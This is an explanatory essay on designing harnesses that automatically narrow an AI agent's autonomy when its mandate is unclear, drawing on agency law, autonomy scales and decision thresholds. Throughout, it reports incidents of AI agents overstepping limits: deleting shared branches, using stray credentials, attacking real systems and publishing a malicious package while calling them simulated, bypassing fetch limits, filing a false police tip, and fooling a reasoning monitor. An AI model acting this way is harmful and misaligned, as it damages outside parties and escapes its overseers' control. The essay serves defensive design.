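# Automatically reducing an agent's autonomy when its mandate becomes uncertain

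## What a mandate is and what it means to narrow an agent's autonomy

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and buying things. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term. They quote OpenAI's version, which describes systems that accomplish tasks "on your behalf". Anyone who acts on another's behalf acts within limits, but the instructions people give to agents seldom state those limits.

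One response to vague limits is to reduce the agent's autonomy automatically. When there are signs that an agent may have strayed outside its instructions, the agent or the software around it switches to a more restricted mode, in which the agent asks before acting, drafts without sending, only reads, or stops. Spacecraft and driverless cars have similar fallback modes, but they usually respond to a fault or a confusing scene, and seldom to doubt about what the owner wanted.

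### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers keep parallel lines of work on a project in *branches*, which can exist on one programmer's computer, on a server the team shares, or both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern that matched the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic has since built a permission system to block deletions like this one, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

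Suppose the agent had first used the version-control program to check when each branch last changed, who changed it, and whether its contents were already in the main version of the project. It would then know everything relevant about the server, and the deletion would be easy, since its credentials allow it and the command takes one line. But the agent still wouldn't know whether the user meant the server at all. Quite possibly the user never thought about the server, in which case there is no answer until somebody asks.

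The user in this story is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The *mandate* is what the principal has authorised the agent to do, including limits the principal only implied, and *mandate uncertainty* is doubt about whether an action lies within it. People can also be unsure how far an agent will go. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which this doubt made some people hesitate to give an agent a prompt.

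Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a language-model agent as a model combined with software scaffolding, such as tools and memory. The *harness* is the part of that software which runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. If the model requests to delete a branch, the harness carries out the deletion, so the request can be intercepted before anything is deleted. *Autonomy* is how far an agent acts without a person's involvement, regardless of what it is able to do. A *reduced mode* is a narrower set of permitted actions that leaves the agent's model and knowledge unchanged.

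### Three kinds of doubt

An agent can be unsure of what is true, of whether it can do something, or of whether it may. The remedies differ.

In another of Anthropic's cases, the uncertainty was about facts. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a computing task on a shared cluster. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. It was clear enough that the user had given permission to cancel their own job, but the agent did not know which job that was. Looking up the owner would have identified the right job, unless the user had several running.

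As an example of doubt about skill, suppose a user tells an agent to merge two named branches whose changes conflict. The user has plainly authorised the merge and the agent can read every file, but the project's tests have failed after both of its attempts. A stronger model or a programmer might manage the merge.

The branch deletion is a case of mandate uncertainty, and Anthropic gives a starker one. An agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The search was easy, but the user had never said that the agent could use credentials that might have been meant for another task. More searching cannot resolve this kind of doubt, and a more capable model would only find the tokens faster. The agent needs an answer from the principal, or something the principal has already said that settles the question.

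Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction when it classifies the causes of dangerous actions. In an "honest mistake", the agent misjudges how far the damage will reach, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test resource. In "overeager" behaviour, the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve of.

Factual uncertainty and mandate uncertainty are easy to confuse because facts bear on the mandate. Suppose the agent learns that a colleague added work yesterday to one of the branches it had classed as old. Its factual uncertainty has fallen, because it knows more about the server, but its mandate uncertainty has risen, because it should now be less sure that it may delete. A system that monitored only the model's confidence in its factual beliefs would give the agent more autonomy when it should give it less. Evidence from machines with uncertain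 sensor readings or uncertain competence therefore applies only partly to mandates.

### Actual authority and ambiguous instructions

Courts have long dealt with vague instructions to human agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of court-made law, is the leading American statement of the rules. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, reprints section 2.02, which defines an agent's *actual authority*. The agent may do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and also whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both kinds of authority depend on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the phrase is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it in context,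 including any circumstances the agent has notice of.

An agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase contract even if nobody mentioned signing. But if the seller has slipped in a clause that sends unrelated injury claims to arbitration, the agent has no authority to accept that clause. One signature can therefore be partly within the mandate and partly outside it, much as a delete command can cover both the user's machine and the team's server.

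*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) treats implied authority as the law's answer to the fact that nobody can list every constraint in advance, a problem computer scientists also have. In the paper's example, a principal asks for overnight delivery by 10 a.m. and allows up to $100. An agent who picks a $95 courier over a $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable lately has probably acted within authority. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

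The rule depends on how the agent reasonably interprets its mandate, not on what the principal privately intended. It applies at the moment the agent acts, so a mandate that looked clear at the start of a task can become doubtful halfway through, when the agent learns something new.

Older cases on plainly ambiguous instructions seem at first to disagree. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) quoted the first Restatement's rule that an agent is not liable for a reasonable but mistaken reading. A brokerage firm fared worse in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy* (1978). While trading in Occidental Petroleum was suspended, a customer told his stockbroker to buy 1,000 shares when the market opened. The broker placed the order before trading resumed, which committed the customer to a pooled price of 18¼. An order placed after trading resumed would have gone through at a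 competitive price, and the stock was selling for 16 shortly afterwards. The customer refused to pay, and the firm sold the shares at 13¼ and sued him for the loss, about $5,000 at those prices.

The court thought that both readings were possible and that the broker should have realised this. It relied on a comment in the Restatement (Second), under which an agent who should see conflicting interpretations at the time of acting ordinarily has no authority to act, and must ask the principal for clearer instructions. The firm bore the loss. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1970) had likewise found that a title company given ambiguous escrow instructions had a duty to call its principal.

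The difference is whether the agent had notice of the ambiguity. An agent may act on its own reading of an instruction unless it ought to see a second reading, in which case it must ask. A human assistant who had just listed the branches on a shared server could hardly deny seeing both. Under the standard in *Rowland*, the assistant's authority to delete ended when the ambiguity became visible. Automatically reducing an agent's autonomy is a way to build that rule into software.

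Anthropic's rule is stricter than the courts' because its permission system treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Read literally, this rule would abolish implied authority, and the book buyer could not sign the contract. In practice, Anthropic exempts reading files and editing within the project, so the strict rule applies to riskier actions.

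There are serious objections to the legal analogy. Riedl and Desai themselves warn that a software agent is not equivalent to a human one, because the law disciplines human agents by making them liable when they overstep. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that an agency relationship depends on control, and that control over an AI agent is spread across model weights, system prompts, tools and scaffolding that the user can neither observe nor change, so no party fits the legal role of agent. These seem good reasons not to treat an AI agent as a legal agent. They weaken the rule on ambiguity less when developers borrow it as a design standard, since a harness can make an agent ask without anyone being liable. Still, the brokerage risked losing several thousand dollars if it didn't telephone its customer, while software has no such incentive and is only as cautious as its developers make it.

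### From fixed levels to a setting that moves

Engineers were grading automation well before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) then applied levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. In the branch example, listing the branches is acquisition, working out which are old is analysis, choosing which to delete is decision, and running the delete command is implementation. The user's silence about the server puts only implementation in doubt, so the agent's autonomy can be reduced there while the other three functions stay automatic.

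Designers usually fix such levels once. *What to Automate* (2013) contrasts fixed levels with *adaptable* automation, such as an aircraft autopilot, whose level the operator can change at any time. In *adaptive* automation, the system can change the level itself. Researchers call the power to make this change *invocation authority*. According to *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, it can lie with the person, the computer, or both through mutual suggestions and approvals, and the choice affects workload and performance. Automatic reduction gives the computer authority to lower the level, but this doesn't imply that the computer should also have authority to raise it.

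Similar work is called adjustable autonomy. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) reserves a level of its scale for agents that decide when to hand control back to a person. It also cites a design by Milliken and Milliken in which a robot chooses its level of autonomy based on an estimate of the user's expertise. That robot responds to doubt about the user's skill rather than doubt about what the user has permitted.

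*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for language-model agents, based on the role left to the user. The levels apply to the running example roughly as follows.

| Level | User's role | What happens after "clean up old branches" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The agent suggests a command and runs it only when the user says so |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work |
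| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks what the user wants to keep |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the branches and seeks a yes before consequential deletions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent deletes; the user can read the log or press an off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capabilities. They also distinguish autonomy from the tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy. A reduced mode can restrict either the tools, by removing the delete command, or the autonomy, by requiring a person to approve each deletion.

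Their scale leaves open the hardest part, which is how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. They list this as an unsolved question at the approver level, and the test they propose for assigning levels does not answer it either. An evaluator runs the agent on benchmark tasks, first alone and then with increasing help from a user, until it reaches a set success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. Because this measures skill, an agent that identified stale branches perfectly would be rated level 5 but would have no more permission to touch the server than it had before.

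### The control loop

Designs that automatically reduce autonomy can be described as a loop with five parts: signal, threshold, reduced mode, handover and return. The branch example includes all five.

The agent starts in its ordinary mode, in which it can run commands without asking. It lists the branches on the server and writes the deletion command. Before the command runs, the harness checks it for *signals* that the mandate is in doubt. It finds that the command destroys something, its target is shared, and the user's message never mentions a server. A *threshold* sets how strong the signals must be to require action. Suppose the developers have decided that any irreversible action on a shared resource needs the user's explicit authorization. The signals and the threshold together make a *trigger*. Here the signals meet the threshold, so the trigger fires and the harness carries out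 a *downgrade*, an automatic switch to a narrower mode.

In the reduced mode, the agent can read the server but not delete anything on it. The mode can allow more or less of the agent's other work. Stopping all work would be safe, but the user would come back from lunch to find nothing done. The agent could instead keep sorting the branches and prepare a list.

The *handover* comes next, when the agent passes the decision to a person. A bare request for permission to run a command would tell the user little, so the agent might instead report that 31 branches on the server look old, that 26 of them are already part of the main version, and that the other five hold colleagues' work that exists nowhere else. It might then ask whether the user meant the server at all.

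The *return condition* is what must be true before the agent can return to the wider mode. If the user replies that the 26 can be deleted, the harness can allow those deletions. The reply doesn't give permission for the other five, or arguably for next month's clean-up.

The loop can fail in two ways. If the user had meant the server all along, the downgrade was a *false alarm* that led to an unnecessary question and some waiting. If the user had meant only their own machine and the harness had let the command through, that would have been a *miss*, and the five unmerged branches would be gone.

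## Signals that an agent's mandate has become unclear

A harness has to infer whether an agent's mandate is unclear from signals it can observe, such as the wording of the request, the source of each instruction, the agent's environment, and the record of the agent's actions so far.

Most of the relevant research is about a model's uncertainty over its own answers. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) surveys a shift from scoring the uncertainty of a finished answer to using the score while the model works, for instance to decide whether to call a tool or ask a question. It starts from the standard division into *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance and shrinks with more data. Mandate uncertainty does not fit either category very well, because it isn't noise and more data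 may not reduce it, as in the branch deletion.

### Ambiguous instructions

To detect an ambiguous request, the harness can prompt the model for several independent interpretations, determine the result of acting on each, and measure how much the results differ. The usual measure is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of interpretations that lead to result $i$. Entropy is zero when all the interpretations lead to the same result and rises as they are spread more evenly across different results.

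Suppose the harness samples ten readings of "clean up old branches". Six mean deleting branches only on the user's machine, three mean deleting them there and on the server, and one means deleting them only on the server. The entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.30 bits, which is high given a maximum of 1.58 for three groups.

The entropy depends on how the samples are grouped. Ten samples will probably be ten differently worded commands, and a harness that counted each wording separately would compute 3.32 bits even if all ten commands did the same thing. Researchers who study question answering merge answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy, and call the result *semantic entropy*. For an agent, it seems more natural to group commands by effect, meaning what would still exist after the command had run.

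The harness can also use the same ten samples to decide what to allow and what to ask. Nine of them delete local branches, but only four touch the server, so the harness could let the local clean-up go ahead and hold back the rest. To choose a question, it could use a method in the survey by Hu and colleagues, which is based on *expected information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce the entropy on average. If the agent asks "Did you mean the server?", a no leaves a single reading, while a yes leaves a three-to-one split with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The answer would be yes in four of the ten samples, so the expected remaining entropy is 0.32 bits and the gain is 0.97 bits. Asking "Did you mean your own machine?" would gain only 0.47 bits, because nine samples already agree on that.

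However, samples can disagree for reasons unrelated to the mandate. The model may not know which branches colleagues have merged, or it may be bad at writing search patterns. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues in which an agent tries to identify whether its confusion comes from a knowledge gap, a capability limit or an ambiguous query. These roughly correspond to doubt about facts, skill and mandate. A harness can partly separate them by giving every sample the same list of branches and asking for the intended scope in words rather than a command. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about the request.

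Another check doesn't rely on the model's doubt at all. Tools take arguments, and a deletion tool could require one called "location". The harness can then look for anything in the user's messages that settles its value, and here it would find nothing. A missing argument is a gap in the request, whereas entropy describes the spread of the model's output, and the two can come apart:

| | Samples agree | Samples disagree |
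|---|---|---|
| **The request settles the argument** | Go ahead | Probably doubt about facts or skill: look something up, or use a stronger model |
| **The request leaves it open** | The model is filling the gap with a habit: ask, if the action matters | Ask |

The bottom-left cell is the dangerous one. If a model has learned mostly from scripts that clean up servers, all ten samples may include the server, and the entropy will be zero even though the user never mentioned it. The argument check also has a drawback. A harness that required explicit words for every argument would keep prompting the user for details that any competent assistant infers. The check also depends on the tool's design, because a command line that accepts any text has no empty slot to detect.

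Small samples can also miss less common readings. If the model includes the server in one reading out of ten on average, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that none of ten samples will include it. Taking thirty samples reduces that chance to 4% but uses three times as much compute.

A confidence score also needs to distinguish between individual cases, not just be right on average. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Taubenfeld and colleagues that well-calibrated scores often do badly at separating right from wrong reasoning on a single problem. In the extreme case, a model that reports 80% confidence in everything and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing which requests to ask about.

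### Unclear authority

An instruction can be clear but come from someone with no right to give it. Suppose the agent opens a project file and finds an instruction for clean-up tools to delete every branch whose name starts with "release". Ten readings of that line would produce the same interpretation, but the harness needs to determine who wrote it and whether that person has the authority to give the agent orders.

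*Provenance tracking* keeps that information. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security research on agents, places it at several points in an agent's work. Software labels each input with its source on entry. The label carries over to whatever the model derives from that input, a process called *taint propagation*, so a plan based on an untrusted web page is also untrusted. When the plan needs permission, the harness checks the labels, and it logs each step for later review. In the branch example, the user's message would carry the label "principal" and the file the label "project data". The command to delete release branches would inherit the file's label, so the harness can detect that the command is destructive and that no principal chose its target.

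Shi and colleagues also propose a formula for turning trust into a decision. They divide trust by risk to get a *safety margin ratio*:

$$\text{SMR} = \frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P}$$

Here $T_B$ is trust in the agent's beliefs about the world, $T_I$ is trust in its plan, and $R_P$ is how destructive the action could be. The agent acts above a high threshold and asks the user between that threshold and a lower one. The system refuses below the lower threshold.

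For example, deletion on the server might have a risk of 0.5, with thresholds at 1.0 and 1.5. If the user named the branches, both trust scores might be 0.9. Their product divided by the risk is 1.62, so the agent deletes the branches. If the pattern came from a file that any colleague can edit, trust in the belief might fall to 0.7 and the ratio to 1.26, so the agent asks. If it came from a random web page, that trust might be 0.3 and the ratio 0.54, so the agent refuses.

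The arithmetic is easy, but these numbers are invented, and better ones would be hard to find because there is no unit for trust in a belief. Scoring colleagues' files at 0.5 instead of 0.7 would make the agent refuse instead of asking, so a developer who picks the score is deciding how much authority colleagues have. The labels seem more useful than the ratio because a developer can write down the rule about colleagues and argue about it.

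Shi and colleagues use a proof to argue for checking trust during the run. Suppose an agent is told to simulate a program and delete everything if the program ever finishes. A checker that could always tell in advance whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program finishes, which no algorithm can do. The proof is correct, but it only rules out a perfect advance verdict on every possible agent. A harness that refuses to run the deletion prevents the harm whether or not the program finishes.

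Their more practical argument is that a fixed permission allows bad uses as well as good ones. An agent with permission to read email can summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links. Provenance helps because the harness can check whose text led to the search for links.

Provenance is hard to track when a model paraphrases. If the model summarizes a web page that contains a dangerous instruction, the instruction is now in the model's own words. A strict system marks everything the model writes after reading the page as tainted, which within an hour is nearly everything, while a lenient system loses track of where the instruction came from. The same problem occurs between agents. Zhang and colleagues note that one agent may receive a doubtful claim from another and treat it as fact.

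An agent can't settle questions of authority from labels alone, either. A user who writes "do what the to-do file says" authorizes the agent to follow the file, but presumably not a line that someone adds tomorrow. Two principals may also disagree, as when a company's standing instructions forbid deleting shared branches and an employee asks the agent to delete one. The harness can detect this conflict, but because both messages carry a trusted label, it needs a rule of precedence to resolve it. Without one, the only sensible response is to ask.

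Credentials cause a similar confusion, since they show what a system will allow and not what anybody authorised. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes an outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Two people were supposed to sign off on any change to the live system, but Kiro, working on a bug with one engineer's high-level permissions, skipped that step. A cloud service in mainland China then went down for about thirteen hours. The access was genuine, but under the sign-off rule one engineer couldn't authorise the change alone. A harness that recorded the source and conditions of the agent's access would have had grounds to reduce the agent's autonomy.

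### Unfamiliar situations

A developer might want an agent to become more careful in unfamiliar situations, as people do. A simple novelty detector turns a description of the current situation (the request, the tools, the systems the agent has reached) into a vector and measures its distance from the vectors of earlier runs. If the distance is larger than in, say, 99% of ordinary runs, the detector flags the situation.

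Novelty is an imperfect signal that an agent's mandate has become unclear. If a user asks for a program in a language the agent has never used, the task is new but the mandate is clear. An agent may also exceed its mandate during routine work, for example by deleting branches on a familiar server with a familiar command.

It is also unclear who decides that the situation is new. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to outsiders' computer systems. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. The evaluators told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and the models attacked real targets over seven runs. None of the prompts listed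 which systems were in scope.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security vendor's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet around it was a simulation.

Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized that it was acting on a real system. Researchers showed each tool output from the run, without the surrounding history, to a separate instance of Mythos 5. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated the system as real for 1% of its actions. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the remaining 27%. A novelty signal based on the agent's own commentary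 would not have triggered for nearly the whole run, although the model was able to recognize the evidence in the tool outputs.

The model's behaviour hardly changed even when it expressed doubt. The researchers re-ran it from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. It gave up the original route only when a line in the tool output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package. This is a strong argument for having the harness reduce the agent's autonomy, since an agent can express doubt and still proceed.

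A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was in scope because it was reachable from the exercise and had the same name as the fictional target. This assumption about its mandate was wrong, and the model almost never questioned it. It lacked information about authority, and when Anthropic re-ran parts of the transcript with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

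These cases suggest that a change in the conditions under which someone gave permission is a more useful signal than novelty. The evaluators had stated one such condition, that there was no internet. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881, and a harness checking for replies from public addresses could have stopped the run there. In a third incident, an internal research model lost its target because the evaluation environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and attacked others near it on the network. Permission to attack a particular machine arguably lapses when that machine disappears. When researchers re-ran this transcript and offered a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model used it every time within four turns of discovering the loss.

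Conditions can be checked only if someone has stated them. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. An alarm for internet access across all runs would therefore produce almost entirely noise, but it would be informative in a run that is supposed to have no internet.

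Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case where internet access would not have signalled an unclear mandate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybertesting exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Every condition about network access was met, so a harness would have needed a list of permitted targets to detect that the model had gone out of scope.

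### Anomalies during the run

An agent's own history can also show that something has gone wrong. The harness already logs every tool call and its result, so it can count how often the agent has been refused and check whether its next attempt reaches the same thing by another route. If the server rejects a deletion and the agent then finds a second token and tries again through the web interface, the two commands together are more informative than either one alone.

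Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases of this kind. In one category, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. In another, it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In a third, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents.

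Counting how often an agent is refused could miss the remaining category, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. In the case described in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), it sent a police department an invented tip. Nothing needs to block an agent from filling in a public form, so the count could stay at zero. Rijo notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, so we can't tell how often a run of refusals came before the unwanted action, or how often the same pattern was harmless persistence. A flaky network also produces repeated failures, and users generally want an agent to try again.

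The Mythos 5 run shows what a counter could do. From about action 85 to action 300, the model tried one email provider after another to open a PyPI account. It then spent about 260 actions looking for a phone number and, briefly, for money. It didn't publish the package until around action 1,400. A rule that ended the run after, say, twenty failed registrations would probably have done so more than a thousand actions before any outside system installed the package.

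That stretch of the run also shows *drift*, in which an agent moves gradually away from its task. Each step followed from the one before. The model sought a phone number for an email address, the address for an account, and the account for the package. The oddity becomes obvious only when the current action is compared with the original request, because a hacking exercise against a fictional company hardly calls for finding cryptocurrency. A drift detector should therefore give a second model the user's request and the proposed action, and ask whether the action plausibly serves the request. It will do badly when the route is surprising but legitimate, such as when a bug's cause lies in another team's code.

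Small doubts also add up over a long task. If each of twenty independent steps has a 2% chance of leaving the mandate, the chance that at least one does is 33%, yet a trigger set at 5% per step would never fire. Zhang and colleagues describe two methods that carry uncertainty forward from step to step. SAUP, by Zhao and colleagues, gives more weight to pivotal steps. UProp, by Duan and colleagues, separates uncertainty from the current step from uncertainty passed on by earlier ones. Both methods deal with uncertainty about getting the task right, so adapting them to mandates would mean scoring something different at each step.

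Agents can also lose track of a limit that the user stated clearly. A language model can take into account only a certain amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long task fills the window, the harness usually replaces the older text with a summary, a process called *compaction*. If the summary leaves out a limit from the start of the task, the agent no longer has access to it.

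In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using the agent OpenClaw to sort her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This worked for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but then she connected the agent to her larger main inbox. Fortune (2026) quotes her description of "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. TechBriefly reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but the database entry mentions only an attempt to delete them.

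Yue had stated the limit clearly and the agent had followed it for weeks, so ambiguity did not cause this failure. A harness could have stored her instruction outside the context window and checked after each compaction whether the summary still contained it. If the instruction was missing, the harness could have restored it or suspended deletions until she confirmed. A simple check for unfamiliar conditions might also have helped, because the main inbox was much larger than the one she had tested.

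An agent may overstep a limit even when the limit is in its context. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions, adding a message that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing in the context. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity followed the message, 40% when three turns did, and never without the message. The other two incidents that Anthropic examined in depth followed the same pattern.

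The number of turns since a limit last appeared is therefore a signal that designers can use. A harness can keep this count and repeat the limit just before any action it might forbid. Anthropic tested a single reminder in transcripts where the model was already misbehaving, so the figures may not apply to ordinary work. A reminder that appears before every action could also become less effective.

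### Agents that are confidently wrong

These signals work less well when the agent is confident. Sampling measures how much the model's readings differ, so it misses a misunderstanding that is the same in every sample. If all ten readings include the server, the entropy is zero, even if the user didn't mean to include it. Opus 4.7 was in roughly this position. It met no refusal that it recognised as a limit, its target had the right name, and it had no doubt to report.

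Asking the agent is a poor way to resolve the uncertainty. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 run to ask whether its actions could cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. In its first report, in July, Anthropic had relied too much on the models' own statements, treating the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

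So the signal has to come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is a second model that checks each action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks a dangerous action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests on the recorded incidents, and that the classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But Anthropic ran these tests on incidents it had already studied.

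A monitor that read the agent's reasoning after the fact, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the argument that everything was simulated. A monitor that reads an agent's justification can repeat the agent's mistake. The experiment with isolated tool outputs suggests it would be better for the second model to see the principal's words, the proposed action and the raw evidence, but not the agent's account of them. When Mythos 5 saw the outputs one at a time, it judged 79% of them real, although it had explained them away in context, so the improvement didn't require a more capable monitor.

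Researchers can also look for signals in a model's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into short descriptions to examine 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated. In 44 of them, the description indicated that the environment was real. This mismatch would be a valuable signal if it were reliable, but the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result only weakly suggestive.

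Other signals come from people and records. The server records who last changed each branch, and an agent about to delete a colleague's work is probably outside its user's mandate, however confident it is. People affected by an agent can complain, as the operator of one link-shortening service did to Anthropic, but by then the action is over. The principal can also intervene, as Yue repeatedly tried to do. A message saying "stop" is about as clear as evidence of a mandate gets, so the harness should act on it directly rather than leave the model to interpret it.

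Outside signals still work only if there is some evidence of what the principal wants. Suppose all the old branches on the server are the user's own, the project has no rule about deleting them, and a careful colleague reading "clean up old branches" would also have assumed that the server was included. The user, for reasons they never mentioned, wants them kept. The agent is confident, the monitor agrees, and the records show nothing unusual. Only a trigger based on the deletion being permanent could fire here.

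## Choosing the point at which an agent should stop or ask

Once a harness has a signal of uncertainty, it needs a rule for how much uncertainty justifies interrupting someone. The simplest rule compares the expected loss from acting with the loss from asking.

Let $p$ be the probability that an action is authorised, $h$ the harm if it isn't, and $c$ the cost of asking a principal who reliably gives the right answer. Acting costs nothing if the action is authorised and $h$ if it isn't, so its expected cost is $(1-p)h$. Asking costs $c$ either way. Acting therefore beats asking only if

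$$(1-p)h < c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{h}.$$

If we measure harm in needless questions, $c = 1$. If an unauthorised action would be as bad as 50 needless questions, the agent should act only when $p$ is above 0.98. If it would be as bad as two, the threshold is 0.5. If it would do less harm than one question, the threshold is below zero and the agent should never ask.

In the branch example, nine of the ten sampled readings of "clean up old branches" included the user's own machine and four included the server. Treated as probabilities, these shares give a $p$ of 0.9 for the local branches and 0.4 for those on the server. Programmers can usually recover a branch they deleted locally, so $h$ might be 2 there, and the agent can go ahead. On the server $h$ might be 50, so the agent should ask, and it would have to ask even if nine of the ten readings had included the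 server.

Using one confidence threshold for every action is therefore a mistake. Under a rule of "ask below 90%", an agent that is 91% sure would delete the server branches without asking, even though the expected harm is 4.5 times the burden of asking. It would also ask about trivial local changes when it was 85% sure.

Reversibility affects the rule through $h$, which an agent can sometimes lower by making an action easier to undo. If the agent backs up the server branches before deleting them, the remaining harm is the trouble of restoring them and some confusion among colleagues. That might bring $h$ down to 2 and the threshold to 0.5, and making a backup may be less of a burden than asking a question. The agent can't do anything similar for an email it has already sent.

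The rule minimises losses, but an action that does little harm can still be unauthorised. In *Rowland*, the stockbroker had to telephone the customer because he should have seen that the instruction could be read in two ways, however likely each reading was. A principal who takes that view can add a fixed penalty to $h$ for any unauthorised action, which raises the threshold even for actions that are easy to undo.

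Someone also has to estimate the values in the formula. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly wage, then tunes the threshold on held-out cases. It is harder to estimate $c$ for an agent's user, because people disagree about when they want to be asked. The formula also assumes that the person answers correctly. In the version in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an unreliable helper lowers the threshold.

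*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that $1 - c/h$ is the only threshold that minimises expected loss when the agent's probabilities are accurate. It also shows that a constant bias in the probabilities shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. An agent that overestimates $p$ by five points will delete the server branches when the true probability is only 0.93, and that mistake does more harm than it would with a harmless action.

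### Rejecting, abstaining and deferring

Statisticians worked out the same rule for classifiers. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern recognition systems that can reject a case instead of labelling it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from predicting exceeds a fixed loss from rejecting. This is the formula above, with $(1-p)h$ as the first loss and $c$ as the second. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold.

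Both results depend on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. An agent that is overconfident about some kinds of action but not others might likewise need separate thresholds, even where the harm is equal.

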